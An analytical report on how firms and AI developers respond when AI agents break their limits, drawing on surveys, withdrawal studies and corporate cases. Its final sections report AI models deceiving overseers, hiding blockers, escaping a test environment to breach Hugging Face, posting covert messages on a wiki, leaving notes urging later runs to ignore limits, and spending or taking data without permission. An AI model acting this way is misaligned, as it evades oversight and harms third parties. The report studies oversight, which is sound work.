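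An IBM survey comes closest to showing how firms responded to control problems. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Censuswide polled 3,221 executives in September 2026 at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40 per cent had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

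The other 60 per cent may still have acted, since a firm can shut down an agent without rewriting its policy. Firms that did rewrite their policies may have left the agent running. The survey covered AI in general, so some incidents won't have involved agents. It does suggest that bad news often reaches executives, which counts against a severe mum effect, although executives can't report incidents that their staff kept from them.

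The Alliance's respondents said that when an agent goes beyond its scope, 38 per cent of organisations require a human to approve the action, 24 per cent log it, and 11 per cent block it automatically. These rules apply to single actions. If the payment system blocks every forbidden refund an agent tries to pay, the agent hasn't been stopped, but it may not need to be. The refund shop's fix worked this way. Logging is weaker because the refund still goes out, and the log helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it.

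EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders, and TechInformed reports that 46 per cent of organisations were scaling agents across several departments and live workflows. Since 65 per cent had seen an agent break its limits, between 11 and 46 per cent, or 22 to 93 firms, were scaling up despite having seen an agent act outside its scope. These firms may be escalating, but some will have repaired that agent or be expanding different ones, and EMA's figures don't show how many.

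EMA also asked organisations what had happened to most of their pilots that never reached production. Nineteen per cent had paused them indefinitely, 12 per cent had formally discontinued them and 12 per cent had restarted them from scratch. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* adds the first two figures and reports that firms had paused or ended 31 per cent of agent pilots. But these are shares of organisations, so a firm with one failed pilot counts as much as a firm with fifty. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5 per cent of stalled pilots. A concern can arise before an agent has done anything wrong, so even these cases aren't all responses to a known control problem.

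The figures on speed are estimates of what firms could do, not records of what they did. In EMA's survey, 32 per cent of leaders thought their automated systems could catch and halt a straying agent within minutes, while 55 per cent expected to notice within hours and contain it by hand. In the Dataiku poll, 68 per cent of British CIOs thought it would take more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent. The refund shop's agent, which handles 50,000 requests a month, would process almost 1,700 in 24 hours. Many firms may also struggle to act once they detect a problem, since most lack a plan for shutting AI down, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*.

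### British firms and their agents

British CIOs in the Dataiku poll were also unusually likely to have seen an agent break policy with consequences for the business or its customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53 per cent had, compared with 31 per cent of all 685 CIOs across the eight countries. IT Brief UK reports that Dataiku's previous poll of CIOs included 75 from Britain among 600. If the number was similar this time, the true British figure could be anywhere from about 42 to 64 per cent, which is still above 31 per cent.

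British CIOs might be better at spotting breaches or more willing to admit them. Better monitoring seems doubtful, since their detection times were slow and only 49 per cent could supply an audit trail of what an agent had done.

Another possible explanation is that British firms hold back fewer agents before launch and then see more of them misbehave, which would fit premature scaling. In an earlier Dataiku survey, reported by IT Brief UK, 43 per cent of British data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year, compared with 58 per cent in the United States and 59 per cent in France and Germany. But the two polls covered different people at different times, and Britain is only one case.

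Florian Douetteau, Dataiku's chief executive, distinguishes watching an agent from deciding whether it should keep running, and believes most companies aren't set up to make that decision. Dataiku sells software for managing AI, so he has a commercial interest in this view. The reported figures don't include the share of misbehaving agents that the CIOs' firms withdrew.

### Holding back before anything goes wrong

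Other surveys measure caution in advance. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of firms that let agents change live systems without review, or planned to, fell from 75 to 56 per cent between July and August. Over the same period, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

Of August's 140 respondents, 53 per cent had the final say on buying AI, up from 44 per cent in July. Plumb concludes that the mix of respondents doesn't explain the fall. These decision-makers were keener than respondents as a whole in both months, so having more of them would have raised the overall share. Among them, the share fell even further, from 88 to 61 per cent.

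The move towards human review may be real, but its measured size is unreliable. In the same month, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31 to 59 per cent, and few established products come close to doubling their users in a month. VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each survey drew a separate group, so the two groups probably differed in ways other than their job titles.

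In the August survey, 61 per cent of the firms that tested agents or AI features before release said that, in the previous 12 months, at least one had passed and then caused a failure that customers saw. VentureBeat reports this figure separately from the share of firms that decided to keep human review, so the two figures can't show whether firms limited their agents' freedom in response to such failures. A firm that only dropped a plan to remove human review has avoided one kind of premature scaling, but it hasn't stopped any agent.

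Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a report by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research on 500 enterprises. Almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Agents with little access can do less damage, so firms like these will have less reason to stop them. The firms may give their agents more access later, but a one-time survey can't show whether they test the controls first.

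The highest figure for caution comes from Apono, which sells software for managing access to computer systems. 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* reports that 98 per cent of Apono's cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects. The combined figure doesn't show how many firms reduced a project's scope, because it also counts those that only delayed a deployment by two weeks. It is consistent with Economist Enterprise's finding that most firms deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate them, since a firm can slow its deployments slightly and still outpace its security team.

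### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner (2025) predicted in June that firms would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027. The announcement also reports a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, so the forecast is easy to mistake for a survey finding. The poll covered investment in agents and did not measure cancellations. Nineteen per cent of respondents said their organisation had invested significantly, 42 per cent had invested conservatively, 8 per cent had invested nothing, and 31 per cent were waiting or unsure.

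Gartner expected firms to cancel agent projects because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the third has much to do with control, and Gartner gave no breakdown by reason. It also said that most agent projects at the time were early experiments, many of which would end before any agent did real work. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear aims.

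Even if the forecast proves right, it won't show what share of projects with control problems firms stop. Suppose firms cancel 42 of 100 projects, 12 of them because of control problems. If 28 of the 58 surviving projects also have control problems, firms have stopped 12 of 40 such projects, or 30 per cent. If only three of the survivors do, firms have stopped 12 of 15, or 80 per cent.

A later forecast is closer to the subject because it concerns agents that have already caused trouble. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in production. Demoting an agent means reducing its autonomy, for example by requiring a person to approve each action that it used to take alone, which would count as narrowing. However, the forecast counts firms, so it has the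 same problem as Sinch's 74 per cent.

Sinch's figure is about 46 per cent of all firms in its sample, including those with no live agent. That is much closer to Gartner's forecast of 40 per cent than the figure for firms with live agents, which seems to put firms far ahead of the forecast already. The two still aren't comparable, because Sinch asked only about customer communications and screened out firms with no plans for AI there, while Gartner's forecast is about autonomous agents in general.

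### Asking about agents instead of firms

The surveys show that many firms have stopped at least one agent. Sinch's results imply that more than a thousand have, mostly for reasons that amount to control problems, so firms don't always keep such agents running. None of the surveys reports what share of faulty agents firms stop, or how long those agents run before firms stop them.

Keil and colleagues came closer with IT projects in the 1990s, when they asked auditors how many of their last five projects had escalated. A similar survey could ask auditors about the last five agents they knew had broken their limits, and how many of those the firm had stopped, narrowed or repaired within 30 days. If 361 auditors answered, the same number who gave the earlier estimate, their answers would cover up to 1,805 agents. The survey could also ask how many of the five had since gained users, tasks or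 permissions.

The auditors would still rely on memory and hindsight, and they would know only about agents whose faults someone had noticed. In EMA's survey, 47 per cent of organisations had no automated central inventory of their agents, and 46 per cent couldn't easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days, so many firms would struggle to calculate their own stop rate.

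## What has made organisations withdraw AI systems?

Many firms can't reconstruct what their own agents have done, but journalists, courts and campaigners have described some public withdrawals of AI systems in enough detail to show what the warning was and how long the organisation took to act. Most of these systems were not agents. They scored benefit claims, recognised faces or answered questions, and people usually acted on the results. Their owners still had to decide, like a firm with a faulty agent, whether to repair the system, limit its use, drop it or keep it.

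### Ninety-one abandoned systems

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They selected the 143 entries whose account of the owner's response contained a word such as "suspension", "withdrawal" or "scrapped". After reading these, they removed 52 because the case did not involve an AI system or the owner had kept the system, for example by updating it or bringing it back. The remaining 91 were cases of abandonment, dating from 2016 to 2025.

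Organisations had already put 77 of the 91 systems (85 per cent) into use. Many cases had several causes. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 cases. Criticism from the public, experts or the press contributed to about half, legal or regulatory concerns to about 40 per cent, and technical problems such as poor performance to about a quarter. Shortages of money, staff or computing power were a factor in only four.

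That last figure is probably too low, because outsiders can see a protest or a lawsuit more easily than a budget. Chappidi and Singh give the example of Alpaca, a language model that Stanford University took offline. Critics had objected that it produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Either could have led to the withdrawal.

The 91 cases make up 4.3 per cent of the database, but that is not the rate at which organisations stop AI systems with known faults. The database lists incidents and controversies rather than faulty systems, and it includes scams that only pretended to use AI. The 91 also exclude cases in which the owner narrowed a system without dropping it. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its screening tool. A stop rate would include that change, because the company gave up the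 disputed part.

The larger problem is that people mostly report failures that outsiders have noticed. Suppose organisations own 1,000 faulty systems, 100 of them attract bad press, and the owners withdraw five of those. The database will show a withdrawal rate of 5 per cent, whatever happens to the other 900. The true rate is 40.5 per cent if the owners quietly stop 400 of those, and 0.5 per cent if they stop none.

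To find less public cases, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. These practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, 23 that they thought worth building, and five that they thought should have been stopped but went ahead. Only one of the 12 was abandoned at the deployment stage. The reasons were also more ordinary than those in the database: teams lacked usable data, managers changed their priorities, or somebody found that buying a product was easier. In four of the 12 cases, the project had no proper definition of success.

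Most of these practitioners described no set process for deciding whether to build or stop. One of the five who would have stopped was working on a tool to extract details from leases. They had warned that the underlying model might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product anyway, a small example of the deaf effect.

Organisations abandoned 12 of the 17 projects, or 71 per cent, which is closer to a stop rate than any figure in the database. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 87 per cent, and the count covers abandonment for any reason, not just faults. Chappidi and Singh recruited through professional networks and found that people were more willing to describe projects that had continued than ones that had ended.

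### How campaigns end an algorithm

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up a harmful algorithm, of which 24 (60 per cent) had succeeded. That is about 14 times the share in Chappidi and Singh's study because the two teams chose their cases differently, although both used the AIAAIC Repository. Johnson and colleagues combined cases they already knew with others from three incident databases, experts and web searches. They kept 40 that covered different fields and had plenty of public documentation, and stopped when further cases yielded no new themes. This is a reasonable way to learn how campaigns unfold, but it can't show how often they succeed.

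The researchers divide a campaign into six phases. In discovery, outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. In diagnosis, they test it or investigate how its owner built it, and in dissemination they publicise their findings. In dialogue, the owner answers its critics, and in decision, the owner or an authority chooses what to do. The last phase, death, covers what happens to the technology and the people it affected. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

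Organisations often deny criticism of their AI systems at first. When an Instagram user posted harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the charity accused her of lying. The vice-president retracted the accusation after other users protested, and the charity eventually dropped the chatbot. Twitter, by contrast, immediately acknowledged complaints of racial bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who accepted criticism quickly also acted sooner.

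Publicity could end a long-running project within weeks. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation. In Arkansas, it took three years and a court ruling to remove an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care hours. In a similar case in Idaho, the claimants' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on expert fees.

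Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments withdrew systems used on people who often didn't know an algorithm was involved. Independent audits, media coverage and notice before launch also sped up withdrawal. A stand-alone chatbot was easier to withdraw than an algorithm that other work depended on. After courts ruled against algorithms for allocating care, officials had to hurry to train human assessors. The refund shop would be in the same position if it had dismissed its clerks before it found the agent's faults.

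These are patterns in 40 selected cases, and Johnson and colleagues did not separate the effect of publicity from the seriousness of the fault. A worse algorithm may attract more coverage and also give its owner more reason to drop it. In Oregon, publicity probably had a direct effect, since the pilot had run for four years and the decision to end it came within a fortnight of the article. The researchers also suspect that some owners had undisclosed financial reasons for withdrawing their systems.

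Most owners in the study who dropped a system left its past decisions in place, so rejected job applicants, for instance, were not reconsidered. A settlement in Idaho, however, did restore people's earlier care budgets. A shop whose agent had wrongly refused refunds could likewise find those customers and pay them, but only if it had kept the agent's records.

### Cancelled government systems

Public bodies leave more written records than companies do. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. More than half were in policing and law, partly because many American cities had banned facial recognition.

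Governments stopped 31 of the 61 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use. Of the 31 cancellations after a system was in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. Some involved both, so between 18 and 31 had at least one. Redden and colleagues conclude that this kind of outside pressure usually precedes a late cancellation. However, they found many cases by searching media reports, which would favour cancellations that journalists had covered.

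Across all 61 systems, though, the most common factor was officials' doubt that the system worked, which contributed to 31 decisions. Criticism from civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Press coverage may have prompted officials' doubts, but the figures still suggest that governments sometimes stop without being forced to by outsiders.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg withdrew PRECOBS, software that predicts where crimes will happen, in a more orderly way. Its police tried the software for about four years. The state involved a data protection officer from the start, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue. The trial was long, but the state had arranged to collect evidence and was willing to act on it.

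Australia's "robodebt" system, which sent people false demands to repay welfare benefits, ran for nearly four years. A fraud-detection system in Michigan ran for two years. Both continued through critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Both governments made the accused prove their innocence, so people on low incomes bore most of the harm from the errors, and some lost their homes. The errors brought in money, which is enough to explain why the agencies were slow to stop the systems, even without sunk costs.

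Contracts can also delay the withdrawal of an AI system. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system. The automated system wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps and medical cover, but the contract still bound the state, and the two sides sued each other. A firm that rents an agent by the month avoids this problem, although one with a three-year contract may not.

### Systems that come back

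Some systems return after a withdrawal. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later operated them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh excluded such cases from their 91 withdrawals. They removed 52 of 143 apparent withdrawals for various reasons, so recorded returns make up at most 36 per cent of the 143. Any systems whose return went unreported would still be among the 91.

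Johnson and colleagues instead counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it, even if others still used it. One of their cases was PredPol, crime-prediction software that dozens of American police departments had bought. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police-technology firm, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software.

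This matters for agents because firms often buy them, or the models they run on, from the same few suppliers. If the refund shop withdraws an agent after finding a trick that makes it overpay, the withdrawal would count as a stop in any survey, but other shops with the same agent may still be exposed.

Many of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey thought their organisations would revisit abandoned systems, and some named the conditions. One team had dropped a chatbot for public-assistance applications partly because of misinformation and overreliance. It would reconsider the chatbot if employees had more time, though that alone would not make the answers more accurate. Another team had dropped a tool for spotting high-risk labour practices at sea because it had no reliable data on which cases were genuine. It would try again in partnership with front-line organisations, which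 might be able to supply such data.

Relaunching a withdrawn agent is sometimes justified, as when the refund shop first installs a limit in the payment system and tests it. A researcher who recorded only the relaunch would confuse this with a relaunch of the same faulty agent. They would also need to know what changed in between and what evidence the owner had that the change worked.

### Zillow and Moody's

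Companies publish less than governments and usually choose what to disclose, but Zillow, an American property website, had to disclose a large loss. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold houses, using an algorithm to estimate what they would sell for. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* reports that the business did reasonably well at first, but that its model failed to adjust when the housing market became more volatile in 2021. In the last quarter of that year, Zillow lost an average of $25,000 per house sold. The business lost $881m in 2021, and Zillow had closed it by February 2022.

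Zillow's failure was hard to ignore because the company had bought the houses with its own money. Every bad price estimate appeared in its accounts within months as a loss on a particular house. The software was not an AI agent, and staff could still halt it.

The same article describes a slower failure at Moody's, a credit-rating company. In 2000 Moody's built a model to help rate bundles of home loans, and in 2006 it extended the approach to subprime loans, made to riskier borrowers. It estimated losses on these from the record of safer loans instead of collecting fresh evidence. This was premature scaling of a rating model, not an AI agent. Lenders' standards were falling, but a senior Moody's executive later testified that this was "the elephant sitting on the table", which a committee he sat on should have discussed but never did.

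By 2008 Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating. Investors who relied on those ratings bore the first losses, and Moody's agreed only in 2017 to pay $864m to settle claims over its ratings. Zillow lost about as much, but it paid within the year. This suggests that firms stop sooner when they bear the cost themselves. Two cases can't prove it, but robodebt and Michigan's fraud system fit the same pattern.

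### Klarna kept its assistant

Klarna returned to recruiting people in 2025, but on a smaller scale than it seemed. The company had launched a customer-service assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, early in 2024. Klarna said at the time that the assistant was handling two-thirds of chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and expected it to add $40m to that year's profit (Fortune, 2024). Fifteen months later Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and promised that customers could always reach a person.

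By then the company had taken on two freelance agents under the new scheme, Ivanova reported. It still relied on a few thousand outsourced human agents, whom Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So the assistant had never taken over all the work, and the change was mainly in which people did the rest.

Klarna's use of AI kept growing. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that the assistant was doing the work of 800 staff in May 2025. That autumn, Customer Experience Dive reported that it was doing the work of 853, 22 per cent more than the original 700, and had saved $60m. Customer service and operations still cost Klarna $50m in that quarter, up from $42m a year before. Revenue grew by 26 per cent, so the cost fell from about 5.9 to 5.5 per cent of revenue.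 In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people left, according to Fortune.

The problems with Klarna's assistant seem to have been about quality, not control. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it quoted the company's documents, passed him to a person quickly and did not invent things. Klarna says satisfaction never fell. The company redirected the project by giving human staff more of the difficult cases, which is a mild form of de-escalation. This case is weak evidence of what a firm does when an agent breaks its rules.

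### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages are closer to a control problem, but Amazon and the press disagree about the cause. In mid-December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make some changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

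Amazon blamed the interruption on user error. It said that somebody had misconfigured access controls and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates this statement to about 20 February. The interruption affected one service, which tracks customers' costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with wider permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for approval by default.

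Both accounts may be right. The role could have allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro could still have proposed doing so. If so, the agent stayed within its permissions, but its operator had given it broader permissions than anybody intended. A firm in that position effectively has a control problem, because it doesn't know what its agent can do.

Amazon said it had since required a second person to review access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counted as a reviewer or whether the rule covered access by agents. Even so, the rule limited what an engineer could do alone. Yet Amazon had also been pushing for greater use of its AI programming tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that the company's leaders wanted 80 per cent weekly use and tracked progress towards that goal.

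Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one on 5 March that kept customers from paying or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises two press accounts of what followed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting on 10 March. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the phrase was deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical systems.

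The deletion may reflect the mum effect, with staff softening bad news for a wider audience, or it may have corrected a claim that turned out to be wrong. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was a system that let one team's mistake spread too far. Both faults seem to have been necessary, since either better advice or a tighter limit on how far the mistake could spread would have prevented the damage.

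Reports also differ on what Amazon changed. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reported that experienced staff would have to review code changes made with AI, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents this requirement as fact. Amazon says reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI are false, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes.

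NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers would have to document each change and get two people to review it, whether or not they had used AI, so the report and Amazon's denial could both be true. Amazon probably tightened its rules for a time on the systems that matter most to shoppers, but a special review for AI-assisted work is unconfirmed.

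The same documents make this a weaker example of a firm restricting its AI. They link an AI tool to an incident on 2 March that lost about 120,000 orders, but they attribute the 5 March outage, which lost 6.3 million, to a change released without formal approval. If the larger outage prompted the reset, Amazon would probably have tightened its rules even without the AI tool's mistake.

| Case | Warning | Who saw it | Time to action | What the firm did | Did use grow later? |
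|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Losses on houses sold | Managers and investors, through the accounts | Closed by February 2022, after the market turned in 2021 | Ended the business | No growth reported |
| Klarna, 2024–25 | Complaints and lower quality | Customers and the chief executive | 15 months after launch | Recruited people for harder cases | Yes, from the work of 700 staff to 853 |
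| AWS, December 2025 | 13-hour interruption | Engineers, then the press | Within about two months | Required review of access to live systems | Not reported |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Four serious incidents in a week | Customers and senior managers | Eight days after 2 March, but over five months after the first incidents | Reportedly began a 90-day reset | Not reported |

Only Zillow withdrew its system altogether. The times to action are also rough, because public accounts seldom give the date when somebody inside the firm first raised the problem. Klarna's 15 months are counted from launch, and its managers may have learned of the complaints at any point in that period. Amazon's time depends on whether it is counted from the outage that customers saw or from the series of earlier incidents that Treadwell's staff had noticed.

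### Stops that nobody records

Most of the withdrawals researchers have documented followed outside exposure or a visible cost. This is partly because exposure and cost make firms act, as the Oregon case suggests, and partly because withdrawals without either rarely become public, so researchers can't include them.

Sinch's survey suggests how many abandonments incident reports may miss. About 1,160 of the firms surveyed said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandonments of AI systems of any kind, worldwide, in ten years of incident reports. Some of the rollbacks in Sinch's survey will have been brief pauses, and some respondents may have exaggerated. But even if nine in ten of those firms had only paused an agent, the remaining 116 would outnumber the 91 abandonments.

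Amazon's December interruption could easily have gone unrecorded too. No customer complained, and the company publicly explained its new review rule only after someone spoke to the Financial Times. If Amazon introduced the rule before the article, as its statement implies, it narrowed access without outside pressure. Firms may do this often. AI companies' decisions about their own models can also be hard for outsiders to see.

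Firms may also often leave faults alone when they attract little attention, and the public record would not show this either. The refund agent in Amla's story paid out more than policy allowed, so the customers it favoured had no reason to complain. The cost was spread over many small payments, unlike a $25,000 loss on a house. An agent that reads files it doesn't need may cost nothing until the data leaks. In cases like these, neither press coverage nor the accounts will prompt the firm to act, so it will stop the agent only if somebody inside is looking for the fault and has the authority to act on it.

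## Do AI developers hold back their own models and agents?

AI developers employ people to look for faults in their own systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their models before release, and their staff use agents to write code and run experiments. They are better placed than most firms to notice a control problem, but they also face stronger competition than most. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week of September 2026 that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

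Unlike the refund shop, which rents its model, developers can also retrain a faulty model, so they often have good reason to keep working on it.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that day that OpenAI had scrapped a release planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI withheld the model because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

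Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which relays the Journal's report, describes the model as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. If so, the fault was closely tied to the model's main selling point, since a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relays a New York Times report that also attributed the decision to safety standards.

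Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. It is also unclear whether "the bar" was a score OpenAI fixed in advance or a judgement it made after seeing the results. This matters because a fixed score is much harder to relax when a rival is about to release something.

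This is still the clearest case of a developer holding back a model. OpenAI acted before any customer had the model and before the press reported the problem, whereas most documented withdrawals of other AI systems followed outside exposure. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by stopping. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since 3 September, and two smaller models had followed it. A company that releases models every few weeks can drop one and probably reuse much of the work in the next.

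The next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce it.

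OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception and, seven weeks later, released GPT-6.2 with a known honesty problem and a partial remedy. The two decisions may be consistent, because failing to report a missing file could be a much smaller fault than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows only that GPT-6.2 behaves about as well as a model already on sale. Running GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 through the same tests would show whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that led it to cancel the earlier release.

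### Pausing a model and bringing it back

OpenAI had paused one of its own systems earlier in the year, a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's limited internal use, during which it got round restrictions in ways that the company's tests had not covered. On one occasion, it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

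OpenAI cut off internal access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

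The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the problem openly. He objected that the company resumed using it with better monitoring but without removing its tendency to put its goal ahead of its instructions. He would lock such a model out permanently, as one would an employee who keeps trying to get around the rules.

A working limit can be enough even if the model is no better, as it was for the refund agent. But the shop's limit stops every refund outside policy, while OpenAI's monitor stops most of the misbehaviour it has been tried on. OpenAI also built its tests partly from the failures it then replayed, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The replay supports the limited access that OpenAI restored, but not opening the model to everyone.

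### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately pausing research work in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI gave no date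 for resuming it.

The new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also has something close to a stopping rule. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default when a team is in doubt, whereas at most firms an agent keeps running until somebody decides to stop it.

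OpenAI told Engadget (*OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*) that before the breach it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways". It still let models that could run code keep their internet access in some research work until July, and its monitoring did not yet cover all work in which models used tools. This is the nearest thing to escalation in OpenAI's public record. The early signs probably looked minor at the time, and OpenAI did act on one of them by pausing its long-running model. But it narrowed internet access across its research only after another company had been harmed.

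### Nineteen disclosed incidents

In September OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaving agents under a new framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports. By mid-October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest incident dated from January, and most happened in May or June.

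The table covers some of these incidents along with the two earlier pauses and a breach in Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

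| Incident | Timing | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model exceeded its limits | Before 20 July, when OpenAI described it | Paused internal use, then restored limited access |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July | Deactivated one model; paused research work and resumed it in stages |
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | Public in early September | Promised a disclosure framework; no pause reported |
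| Model in training left notes urging later runs to ignore its limits, 27 times | Disclosed 17 September | Treated it as a matter to investigate; no pause reported |
| Agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website | June; disclosed October | Cut off the live internet during training and testing, partly in response |
| Agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June; found in September | No separate step reported |
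| Breach of the Medicare portal | June; government told in September | No separate step reported |
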